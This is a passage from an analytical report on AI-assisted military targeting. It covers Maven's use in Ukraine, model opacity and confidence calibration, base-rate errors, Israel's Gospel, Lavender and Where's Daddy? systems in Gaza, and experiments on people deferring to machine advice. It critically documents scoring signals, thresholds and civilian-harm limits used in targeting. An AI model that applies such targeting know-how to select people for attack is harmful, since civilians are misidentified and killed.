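The corps made its first large wartime use of the system after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Nobody had adapted the algorithms to Ukraine, snow or Russian tanks, and at first they performed badly. Bateman and Manson describe how staff gathered more satellite images and asked the companies to retrain the models overnight, partly on images of the long line of tanks heading for Kyiv. The programme cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

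By May the corps was frequently sending the Ukrainians "points of interest", a name that avoided implying that the United States was choosing targets in a war with Russia. According to Kraus, a package often included the elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. On some days the corps sent 70 of them, and on the busiest day 267. These totals do not measure accuracy. According to *Point, click, destroy*, Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine, or a thousand in an area ten kilometres by ten. The daily totals are small by comparison, so people were presumably discarding most detections before anything left the headquarters.

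The Ukrainians also had their own tools and direct contracts with foreign firms. Nadibaidze and colleagues collected publicly available information up to September 2024 and caution that they could not verify it independently.

| System | Reported use | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| MetaConstellation (Palantir) | Combines commercial satellite data, heat sensors and drone video, so that a user can ask to see a given place at a given time | Palantir's chief executive claimed that its software was responsible for most targeting in Ukraine; press reports mention only a limited array of AI tools |
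| Kropyva | Sends target coordinates from a tablet to the nearest artillery battery and does ballistic calculations | 90–95% of Ukrainian gunners reportedly use it, but it may contain no AI |
| GIS Arta | Shares enemy locations and assigns missions to artillery | Some experts call it traditional software |
| Griselda | Processes information from satellites, drones, social media and hacked databases | The description as AI, and a delivery time of 28 seconds, come from a government minister |
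| Delta | Gives commanders maps and real-time information | How often they use it, and with what results |

A volunteer group developed Kropyva in 2014. Sending coordinates straight to the nearest battery saves a great deal of time without machine learning, so faster Ukrainian artillery is not in itself evidence of what AI can do. Russian state media reported in 2018 that the army would adopt an automated command system called Acacia-M by the end of 2019. Very little is known about whether Russian forces use such systems in Ukraine.

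### Why a learned output is hard to question

Patriot followed written rules, whereas an image model relies on numerical weights set during training. Developers feed it labelled pictures, it produces a guess for each one, and a training procedure slightly adjusts millions of weights to bring the next guess closer to the label. After enough rounds, the model usually classifies a new picture of a tank correctly, although it contains no written definition of a tank. The weights may respond to whatever tended to appear with tanks in the training pictures, such as tracks in sand. The Modern War Institute (2026) compares the process to a child learning to tell cars apart, and notes that algorithms can sort through more material than people but are not necessarily more accurate.

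Wood and Rebera distinguish two levels of this technical opacity. A system is opaque in practice when the user lacks the skill to examine it, or when it has so many connections that even an expert could never trace them all. It is opaque in principle when no one, including its developers, could understand it, for instance because its internal layers do not correspond to anything people have a name for. In their view, virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

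Even a user who could read the model would not see the data behind it. Training a single Maven algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and the soldier who uses it will probably never see any of them. Gaps in the data may affect particular groups of people. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of software that looks for threats in the way people walk. If the training data included nobody who uses a walking aid or moves differently because of a disability, the software might flag such a person as a threat, and the operator would have no way of knowing about the gap.

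Chaining programs together makes their output more opaque. One program might match a voice to a phone, a second locate the phone, a third connect it with a vehicle and a fourth put a symbol on the map. To take invented numbers, if each step were right 95% of the time and their errors were independent, all four would be right only 81% of the time. Yet someone who clicks on the symbol sees one object and one position. Combining sources can also expose mistakes, but only if the system shows users that the sources disagree. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (Bode, 2025) points out that the outputs also lack the context people normally need to understand behaviour. For example, a man who visits a suspected fighter every week might be his doctor.

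Institutional secrecy also makes Maven opaque. Its budget is classified, and for years the programme has been exempt from journalists' freedom-of-information requests. The Maven Smart System can show people different data according to their role and security clearance, which protects intelligence sources but means that someone might see a target without the report behind it. At least 21 companies helped develop the system, and a company may treat its model and training data as trade secrets. The Ukrainians who received "points of interest" faced a simple form of this problem if the packages contained only a time and a place, with no reasons.

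Lastly, a procedure can make an output opaque by leaving no time, training or records for examining it. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an American targeting expert who told Bloomberg that he could sign off on as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it, or one every two minutes. They also quote an account from Ukraine of two to five seconds between identifying a target and engaging it. Even a perfectly transparent model would be of little use to someone with so little time. If the developers have since retrained the model, an investigator may be unable to find out why a target appeared unless someone kept the old version, the image and a copy of what the user saw.

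### What a confidence score means

Many systems show a percentage beside each detection, which people tend to read as the chance that the detection is correct. This is roughly true when the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten detections scored at 90% are correct, for example. Testers can check this by running the system on known cases and counting how many detections at each score are correct. Without such a check, the score only ranks the model's guesses by strength, and a 90% from one model may mean something different from a 90% from another.

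Many image models calculate their scores by dividing 100% among the classes on a list. If the list contains trucks, buses and buildings but not clouds, the model must still divide its score for a cloud among the listed classes, so it may report a school bus in the sky. Designers can add a class for "none of these", but the model must learn that class from examples too, and nobody can supply examples of everything. Bode lists the inability to say "I don't know" among the typical differences between machines and people.

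Calibration also holds only for conditions like those of the test. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models' success rate fell from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. These are success rates, not confidence scores, but suppose a model was well calibrated in Afghanistan and gave 100 detections there a score of 70%. About 70 of them would be right. In the Philippines perhaps only 30 would be, while the screen could still show 70%, because the score does not automatically fall when the background changes. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested this on standard civilian datasets and found that the usual method of correcting scores after training fell short once the data shifted. Some methods that combine several models did much better, but they require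 more computing.

A score also applies only to what the model was trained to identify. "Truck, 97%" does not indicate whose truck it is, whether the law permits an attack on it or who is standing beside it. Systems normally hide detections below some threshold, so an empty map does not indicate high confidence that nobody is there.

### Screening a whole population

When a system identifies people, even a correct accuracy figure can be misleading. The US National Security Agency reportedly ran a programme called Skynet that analysed mobile-phone records from Pakistan and scored each person to find couriers for terrorist groups. According to Nadibaidze and colleagues, such scores informed drone strikes, though they were probably only one part of how the United States identified targets. Israel's Lavender system, covered in the next section, has raised similar concerns.

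In the opening section's example, most flags were wrong because fighters were rare. The table extends that example to 1,000,000 people, with other proportions of fighters and a second check. The numbers are again invented, and the classifier is right 95% of the time for both fighters and non-fighters.

| Situation | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Share of those flagged who are fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
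| 1% are fighters | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| 0.1% are fighters | 950 | 49,950 | 2% |
| 50% are fighters | 475,000 | 25,000 | 95% |
| 1% are fighters, and a second, independent check must agree | 9,025 | 2,475 | 78% |

The classifier is equally good in every row. What changes is how common fighters are and whether anyone has separate evidence.

The last row is the most encouraging but also the easiest to misuse, because it assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the first's. If the analyst consults the same phone records, a trader or relative whose calls and journeys resemble a fighter's will look suspicious again. The share could then stay close to 16% while everyone involved believed that a human had confirmed the result. The second check also misses some real fighters (475 in this example), which commanders may not like.

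American planners use similar reasoning when they accept weaker algorithms at sea. Bateman and Manson discuss the argument that nearly everything left in a declared war zone in the Pacific is hostile once civilian ships have had time to leave, so a model need only detect that something is there. The arithmetic is sound, since this case matches the third row of the table or better. But the argument fails if fishing boats are still there, and a detector that does not distinguish between kinds of ship cannot show whether they are.

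### Explainable AI and its limits

One proposed remedy is explainable AI, software that gives reasons for its output. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme on it from 2017 to 2021. According to a passage that the Lieber Institute quotes, DARPA claimed that new systems would "have the ability to explain their rationale", describe their strengths and weaknesses and convey how they would behave in future. An explanation might be a heat map of the parts of a picture that most affected the result, or a list of the factors that raised a person's score. Explanations often come from a second calculation that approximates the model's own, so they may not accurately describe what the model did.

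Explanations can expose a bad model. In *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students who saw some of its results, ten said they trusted it. After they saw which parts of the pictures it relied on, only three did. A similar test might show that a tank detector had learned to rely on sand. But these students had studied machine learning and were judging a model as a whole, without any pressure to act, whereas an operator has to judge a single output.

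Two experiments suggest that explaining an AI's outputs may not help people catch its mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right, and did not improve the joint results. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) had people estimate the prices of flats with a model's help. Those who could see the model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. But they did not follow the model more closely overall, so explanations do not always increase reliance. Neither experiment involved choosing targets,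 and trained staff might do better, or worse under stress.

These results fit Skitka's finding that people follow wrong advice mainly because they do not check it. A system's explanation for its recommendation is no substitute for checking, because it comes from the same system and the same data. A plausible explanation may also make people feel that they have already checked.

Wood argued in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) that explanations mainly serve the people who design and repair these systems, and are much less relevant to those who use them in the field. A common reply to the demand for explanations is therefore that users have more need of testing and traceability, neither of which requires anyone to interpret millions of weights. Testing measures how often the system is wrong in the place and season where they will use it. Traceability means keeping a record that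 leads from the symbol on the map back to the sensor, the time and the model version. The Defense Department included both in the ethical principles for AI that it adopted in 2020.

Testing would have to reveal the fall from 70% to 30% between two countries before a strike, and would have to be repeated after each retraining. When companies deliver a new model overnight, there may be no time to test it properly on unfamiliar terrain. Wood and Rebera would rely more on the user's trained judgement, because no test can cover every circumstance that might make an attack wrong. That is reasonable for an experienced officer with time to think, but they also describe judgement as a finite resource, and 80 targets an hour would use it up quickly.

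Traceability helps most when the original evidence settles the question. Wood and Rebera give the example of an opaque system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A human reviews the video and sees that the person has no weapon, so nothing further happens. The reviewer does not need to know why the system made the mistake. A reviewer cannot check a score built from phone records as quickly.

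## Target nomination in Gaza, 2023–2025

On 7 October 2023, militants led by Hamas attacked southern Israel, killed some 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel began bombing Gaza the same day, and journalists later named three systems that helped it choose targets. The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures. Israeli intelligence reportedly used Lavender to give almost every resident of Gaza a score based partly on phone records. Where's Daddy? alerts an officer when a person marked as a target comes home.

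Most of what the public knows about how officers used these systems comes from anonymous members of Israeli intelligence who spoke to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denies the most serious claims. Outsiders have not had access to the software or the strike files, but they can compare some of the claims with official statements, with an officer's lecture from before the war and with one another.

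### What the systems take in and put out

*The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024, updated October 2026) describes the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) as a tool that combines separate sets of data and suggests objects for an analyst to examine for links to an armed group. The military first used it in operations in 2021. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, draws on seven current and former members of the intelligence community, who said the Gospel's output included automatic recommendations to attack the homes of suspected militants. Five sources said the file on each home gave the number of civilians an attack would probably kill. If the general order was "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike any target whose file predicted five or fewer civilian deaths.

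Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in an interview that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that in 2021 its AI-based target division produced 100 a day. He had an interest in making the division look good, and the figures do not show how many of the targets were sound. A source who worked in the division told +972 Magazine that the staff followed a checklist and felt they were judged by the number of targets they generated.

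Lavender rates people from 1 to 100 by how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. This description comes from six intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine for *‘Lavender’* (2024) and said they had used AI to generate targets. The software learns the characteristics of known militants and searches surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million people for the same ones.

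The best evidence for the method comes from identifiable sources. Human Rights Watch (2024), in a question-and-answer analysis of four Israeli digital tools, used a February 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and a 2021 book by the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel. The lecturer described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. Sariel's book lists signs that could raise a person's score, such as sharing a chat group with a known militant or often changing phones or addresses. If Lavender used frequent changes of address, that sign would have become much less informative from 13 October 2023, when Israel told 1.1 million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes.

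Human Rights Watch concludes that the tool in the lecture relied on positive-unlabelled learning. An ordinary classifier would learn from examples of both known fighters and known civilians. With this method, the developers have confirmed examples of fighters only. They add the rest of the population without labels, and the algorithm looks for people who resemble the fighters. This is useful when nobody has a reliable list of civilians, but it makes errors hard to count. If an unlabelled man gets a high score, the data alone do not show whether he is an undiscovered fighter or a civilian with similar habits.

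Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes Lavender differently, as a classifier whose criteria people define in advance, and warns that crude criteria would be little help in determining whether someone is a lawful target. People also shape a learned model by choosing its examples, so the difference matters less than it seems. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's internal security ministry. A model trained on them would tend to flag other people with civilian jobs and similar calling patterns.

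According to the officers, Where's Daddy? is one of several programs that link people to their family homes, track thousands of people at once and alert a targeting officer when one of them arrives home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm other technical details. Its analysis points out that phone tracking locates a phone, which someone other than the target may be carrying. People in Gaza lost phones, swapped them or gave them to relatives. +972 Magazine also reports cases in which a home was bombed after the target had left, because nobody had checked in real time whether he was still there.

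The fourth tool that Human Rights Watch examined estimates how many civilians remain in an area. It divided Gaza into 620 blocks and coloured each according to how far residents had left, using location data from more than a million phones. Officers told journalists that this map influenced what the military could do in an area and which weapons it could use. But Israel had cut the power lines, and a map based on phone locations misses people whose phones have no charge. In 2024, Human Rights Watch also found data that the military had published online, apparently by mistake, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. It could not establish for certain what the data were for. If planners relied on these figures to estimate civilian harm, an error could make an attack look safer for civilians than it was, even if the military had identified the target correctly.

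### From a score to a strike

The officers and the IDF describe very different procedures. The table's middle column gives the officers' account, which covers suspected junior militants in the early part of the war. The right-hand column gives the IDF's published rules and its statement to The Guardian, published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024).

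| Stage | Officers who spoke to +972 Magazine | The IDF |
|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Lavender marks everyone whose score exceeds a threshold set by officers | Analysts identify targets, with help from a database that cross-references intelligence |
| Identity | An officer checks only that the marked person is male | An analyst examines the evidence independently, and an authorised intelligence officer approves |
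| Place | Tracking software reports that he has entered his home | Officers present intelligence on the target to the relevant specialists |
| Civilian harm | A fixed limit applies to every junior target | Commanders assess each strike individually |
| Weapon | Usually an unguided bomb | Staff choose a munition to suit the target and its surroundings |
| Decision | Permission follows if the house is within the limit | An operational commander decides |

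According to the officers, the army at first used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They found 90% were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then approved general use of the lists. From then on, officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence or find out why Lavender had marked a junior target. One source said it was still worth an officer's time to verify the information for senior commanders.

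The remaining check relied on the assumption that the armed groups had no women in their military wings, so if an officer heard a woman's voice on the phone, the software had probably made a mistake. The check could catch a phone a militant had given to his wife, but not one he had given to his son or brother. One senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said most of Lavender's mistakes were of the second kind.

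This differs from automation bias in the laboratory because, in the officers' account, their superiors had decided that checking was unnecessary. B. also preferred the software because he trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He said that the machine "did it coldly". That is a serious argument in the weeks after a massacre, but angry people still set the threshold and decided how many civilians they were willing to kill, which weakens it.

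### Twenty seconds, ten per cent and 37,000 names

Four of the six officers said that Lavender had marked about 37,000 people. B. said that this was the peak and that the number kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. The IDF denies that such a kill list existed.

The figure of 20 seconds per review is B.'s estimate of how long he personally spent on a junior target when he checked that the person was male. Some later accounts omit this detail. Turkish state broadcaster TRT Haber's 2026 summary of a newer +972 investigation, *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale*, calls it the average time the military spent examining a target before an attack.

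Checking 37,000 names at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or just under 21 hours each for ten officers. A much longer review would have been possible. At an hour per name, 200 analysts working ten-hour days would need between 18 and 19 days, and Kochavi said that the target division had hundreds of officers and soldiers. They had other work, and a list that changes daily needs repeated checking. But B. said that he did dozens of these checks a day, and 50 of them would take him only 17 minutes. The protocol did not require longer checks, and a shortage of time seems unlikely to explain why he spent only 20 seconds on each.

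The error rate of about 10% comes from the sample taken two weeks into the war. The analysts checked people whom Lavender had already flagged and judged 90% of them to be affiliated with Hamas, so this figure doesn't measure the same thing as the 95% accuracy in the earlier invented examples. If 10% of all 37,000 names were wrong, that would be 3,700 people. This estimate is approximate, and nobody has published the sample size needed to calculate its margin of error. If the sample had 300 names, for example, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 7% to 13%, or 2,600 to 4,800 people.

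There are better reasons to doubt that the 10% error rate applied to the whole list. The analysts presumably compared the names with other Israeli intelligence, which could share Lavender's mistakes. Hamas governed Gaza, so people could be affiliated with it without fighting for it. The peak figure of 37,000 names also looks too high. If 90% of them were right, Lavender had found 33,300 militants, but Israel put the membership of Hamas at about 30,000, according to +972 Magazine. Islamic Jihad could make up the difference only if Lavender had found nearly every member of both groups. More probably, the peak list was made with a lower threshold or a looser definition than the sample, in which case more than 10% of the names may have been wrong by the sample's standard. B. said that the looser definitions brought in police officers and civil defence workers.

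The army did not strike everyone who was marked. Gaza's authorities counted about 15,000 dead in the first six weeks, including some 10,000 women and children, so most of the 37,000 people on the list at its peak cannot have died in that period. Officers may never have located a marked man, or the expected civilian deaths from a strike on his house may have exceeded the limit. Sources also said that the army would not attack a junior target in a high-rise building, because that required a more expensive bomb. The figure of 3,700 wrong names is therefore not an estimate of people killed by mistake. It is also not an upper limit on civilian deaths, because a strike on a correctly identified man at home could kill his family and neighbours.

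The officers disagree about how long the practice lasted. An officer called E. told +972 Magazine that the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. Yet the general approval to use Lavender's lists reportedly came after about two weeks of war, and another source said that tens of thousands of names were added to the tracking software a few weeks into the war, once ground troops had entered Gaza. The officers may have served in different units or misremembered the dates. It is therefore unclear whether hundreds or many thousands of strikes were based on a 20-second check.

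### The Israeli denial and later evidence

As part of its denial, the IDF rejects reports that its tools "autonomously select" targets. Human Rights Watch also says that the tools are not autonomous weapons and that a human decides on each attack. The officers did not claim that the tools selected targets autonomously, but complained that the human decision had become a formality.

The IDF also told The Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 lecture, in which a senior officer described software that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. According to +972 Magazine, he also said that officers set the threshold for attacking a target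 and that people made the final decision. He may have been describing another tool, or the IDF may not count a similarity score as a prediction.

Some of the disagreement may come from different uses of the word "target". In November 2023, an IDF spokesperson said that the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace". According to the later account, the tools do not generate targets on their own. Both statements can be true if "targets" meant nominations in the first and officer-approved targets in the second. In that case, the later statement gives no information about how carefully anyone examined the nominations.

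The IDF cites its rules, which require an independent examination by an analyst, forbid reliance on the Gospel or Lavender alone, and demand an individual assessment of civilian harm for every strike. These are meaningful safeguards, and a unit that followed them could not have worked as the officers describe. However, a description of the rules is weak evidence against people who say their superiors waived or loosened them. According to Human Rights Watch's *Gaza*, a press release on the analysis, the organisation sent the military detailed questions in May 2024 and received no answer.

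Other newspapers have since supported parts of the story, particularly on policy. Common Dreams' *Israel Accused of Using AI to Pick Iran Targets* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation which found that officers could risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike and up to 500 a day. The military removed the daily limit after a few days. The figure of 20 matches what one of +972 Magazine's sources said about junior targets. Replying to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, the IDF said the tools had "minimized collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate, as quoted by The Jerusalem Post. The military has not published the comparison that would support this, such as error rates for targets nominated with and without the tools.

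The largest collection of testimony so far is *NAZA*, a documentary first shown in September 2026, in which 24 Israeli military and intelligence personnel speak with their faces and voices disguised. According to The Free Press Journal's *NAZA Documentary Backlash* (2026), the chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, called the film a "blood libel" and a distortion of reality, and said military lawyers were considering legal action. Testimony from 24 witnesses is harder to dismiss than testimony from six, but the film is not independent confirmation, because it builds on the reporting by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian, and one of its directors, Yuval Abraham, wrote the investigation of the Gospel. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu responded to the film by announcing a law that could strip people of citizenship for "defaming" soldiers, which would probably discourage witnesses from giving their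 names.

An inquiry with access to the files could compare the marked people with what investigators later learned about them. According to TRT Haber, the newer +972 investigation found that when the military killed someone an algorithm had marked, it recorded that person as a terrorist. If so, the records would hide the system's errors, and retraining a model on them would count its mistakes as successes. The investigation also reportedly found that the military had examined only about 150 cases by August 2026, out of tens of thousands of attacks. TRT Haber's headline calls the Israeli army genocidal, so its summary needs checking against the original investigation.

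### Software or policy

Some of the harm that the officers describe could come from the software itself. Lavender could mark the wrong man, tracking software could follow the wrong phone, and an automated estimate could give the wrong number of people in a house. But +972 Magazine's sources blame much of the killing on decisions that did not depend on an algorithm:

- Who counted as a target: in earlier wars, the army attacked only senior commanders in their homes. After 7 October it extended this to every member of Hamas's military wing, whatever his rank.
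- Permitted civilian harm: two sources put the early limit for a junior militant at 15 and 20 civilians. B. said that it later fell to five, which made attacks difficult, and then rose again. For some senior commanders, the army accepted more than 100 deaths.
- Munitions: three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save expensive ones, and so destroyed whole houses. The IDF says that a clear majority of its munitions were guided. American intelligence estimated in December 2023 that about 45% were not.
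- Warnings: the air force stopped firing a small warning shot at the roof "where there is an enemy".
- Pressure for targets: B. said that superiors shouted at his unit to bring more. On days without enough targets, it attacked people with lower scores.

In the last case, policy and software are hard to separate. A lower threshold brings in people who resemble known militants less closely, so the share of errors will normally rise even though the program has not changed. In earlier wars, a commander who wanted more names would have needed to find more analysts or ask them to accept weaker evidence, and some might have objected. With Lavender, someone only had to lower the threshold. Low-ranking officers could also add people to the tracking software. One told +972 Magazine that he added about 1,200 on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

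Whether AI caused the scale of the bombing is a separate question. +972 Magazine compiled the number of targets Israel attacked in this and earlier operations, and these figures can be used to calculate daily rates.

| Operation in Gaza | Targets attacked | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
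| 2021, the first with the Gospel | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, first five days | 2,687 | 5 | 537 |
| 2023, first 35 days | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

The argument that AI caused the faster pace of attacks starts with the supply of targets. Intelligence sources said that in 2014 and 2021 the air force ran out of targets of military value after attacking 100 to 200 a day for ten days to three weeks. In 2023 it attacked more than 400 a day for five weeks. Before the war, a senior officer had said that AI let the army generate targets faster than it could attack them. Sariel's book had described human analysts as a bottleneck, which software removed. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the military used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy. Its author had earlier argued that the Gospel's role was limited, but found that the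 reports on Lavender challenged many assumptions.

The other reading is that the software served a decision Israel's leaders had already taken. On 9 October 2023, the IDF's spokesperson said that "the emphasis is on damage and not on accuracy". The daily rate was higher in the first five days, before the reported approval to adopt Lavender's lists, than over the first 35. Half of the early targets were "power targets", such as high-rises and public buildings, which sources said the army attacked to put pressure on Gaza's civilians. The 2021 operation also counts against the first reading, because the army already had the Gospel but attacked fewer targets a day than in 2012 and still ran out of them. TRT Haber reports an exchange from the newer +972 investigation that also supports the second reading. Two days into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck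 1,500 targets, and Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. The chief of staff replied that these were the approved ones, and Netanyahu said that he did not care about targets.

The comparison with 2021 is imperfect because the army had two more years to add targets to its files and improve the software, and it was responding to a far deadlier attack. Whether policy alone explains the strikes probably depends on the kind of target. An air force does not need machine learning to find a tower block or a university, so policy is enough to explain those strikes. Striking thousands of low-ranking men at home requires their names, their addresses and a way of knowing when they are there. An officer told +972 Magazine that the army had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The army could still have decided to kill them without Lavender and Where's Daddy?, but finding them would have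 taken much longer, and its analysts would have had to look at each case.

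## Experiments on machine advice about force, 2022–2026

Reviewing each case helps only if the reviewer can spot a wrong nomination and is willing to reject it. Since 2022, researchers have tested this with pictures of aircraft, simulated drone strikes, sonar scans and an imaginary war. In most of the experiments, people gave their own answer, received advice from a machine and could then change their minds. How often they followed bad advice varied greatly, and seems to have depended heavily on whether they had anything to check it against.

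### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took a test for Kahn and colleagues, who published the results in 2026. In each round, the cadets saw a picture of an aircraft and judged whether it was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft. They answered, read a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and then confirmed or changed their answer. Some rounds had no advice, as a control. Kahn and colleagues randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether the text described the adviser as extensively tested or still undergoing testing.

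For comparison, the researchers used 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All were 25 or younger and had attended university. To measure reliance on the AI, the researchers counted only the easier rounds, in which people could work out the answer from a guide.

| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
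| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Kept their first answer when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Modelled rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the AI was right in about half of the rounds counted. The last row comes from a statistical model that covers only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may be the reason, but say they cannot prove it.

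Skill at the task could explain part of the gap. The public sample got 52% of the practice rounds right, about what guessing between two answers would produce, while the cadets got 77%. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has little reason to resist advice, so some of the apparent over-trust may be ignorance of the task or lack of effort. The model adjusts for practice scores, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill. The cadets also knew much more about AI than the public, yet in the model neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted errors, which counts against the view that AI education made the difference. The public also took the test three years before the cadets, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

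The third row, the paper's measure of algorithm aversion, probably does not support Kahn and colleagues' conclusion that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. They describe the test as covering advice that contradicted the first answer, but their totals match the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. If the test included all those rounds, the cadets received correct advice in about 258 of them, and 229 refusals would mean that they rejected it about nine times in ten. It is far more likely that most of them had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. A better measure would count only the rounds in which someone started with a wrong answer and then received correct advice.

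The experiment also says nothing about errors of omission, since nobody had the chance to overlook something on which the AI was silent.

### Experience with AI in nine countries

The civilians came from a much larger survey. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave the aircraft task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In Russia and China they surveyed only city dwellers. They mainly studied how a person's background in AI affects reliance on it, and scored that background from quiz questions, experience with programming and with AI applications, and general familiarity with AI.

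When the advice came from an AI, the modelled chance that someone would change their answer was 20% at the lowest AI background score, 25% around the middle and 16% at the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their understanding. In their account, people who know nothing about AI avoid it, people who know a little rely on it too much, and people who know a lot rely on it about as much as they should.

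The curve does not establish all of that, because it counts every change of answer, whether to a right one or a wrong one. The supposedly averse people at the bottom changed their answers more often than the supposedly well-calibrated people at the top. Only 25 of some 9,000 people answered both quiz questions completely correctly, so there were also very few real experts. The data do support the conclusion that reliance varied modestly with background in AI, and not in a straight line.

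People changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well during practice. They followed a human analyst more readily than an AI when the text described the adviser as extensively tested, but preferred the AI when the adviser was described as still being tested, perhaps because they expected an untrained human to be worse than unfinished software.

Horowitz and Kahn defended using members of the public as subjects by arguing that there was no reason to expect junior military personnel to do the task differently. The later West Point results count against this assumption, so the 2022 figures may overstate how often trained people would defer to the machine's advice.

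### Random advice and a drone strike

People relied on the machine far more when they could not check the evidence again. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight grey pictures of possible targets, each for about two-thirds of a second. A symbol on each picture marked the people in it as enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which one it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times without learning whether they had been right.

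The robot's opinions were random. It disagreed with participants half the time, whether or not they were right. It had also told them that it could make mistakes.

| | In the laboratory (135 people) | Online (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
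| Decisions about whether to fire that went against the first answer after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

After a disagreement, the online participants did worse than they would have done by tossing a coin.

People who kept their answer after the robot agreed with them also became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right. In targeting, this added confidence could matter as much as the reversals, because an analyst who half suspects a man and then sees the software flag him may feel that two sources now support the suspicion.

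The robot's human appearance and physical presence made little difference. In the laboratory, participants responded similarly whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. Online, people reversed their decisions 65.1% of the time when a plain machine showed its opinion in a text box, compared with 67.9% for a talking humanoid. Participants' own uncertainty mattered more, as those in the laboratory who changed their minds had started with an average confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who did not.

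The online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, so deferring to it was reasonable from their point of view. The experiment therefore shows how much people trust an unfamiliar machine by default, but not how long they would keep trusting one whose errors they could see. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures for identifying threats.

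*People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had reported a similar result. Participants had to say which of several people was a terrorist. Nobody who worked unaided chose person C. Of those told that an AI had identified C, 35% chose C, and some explained that advanced AI could not be wrong.

### Serving personnel and longer acquaintance

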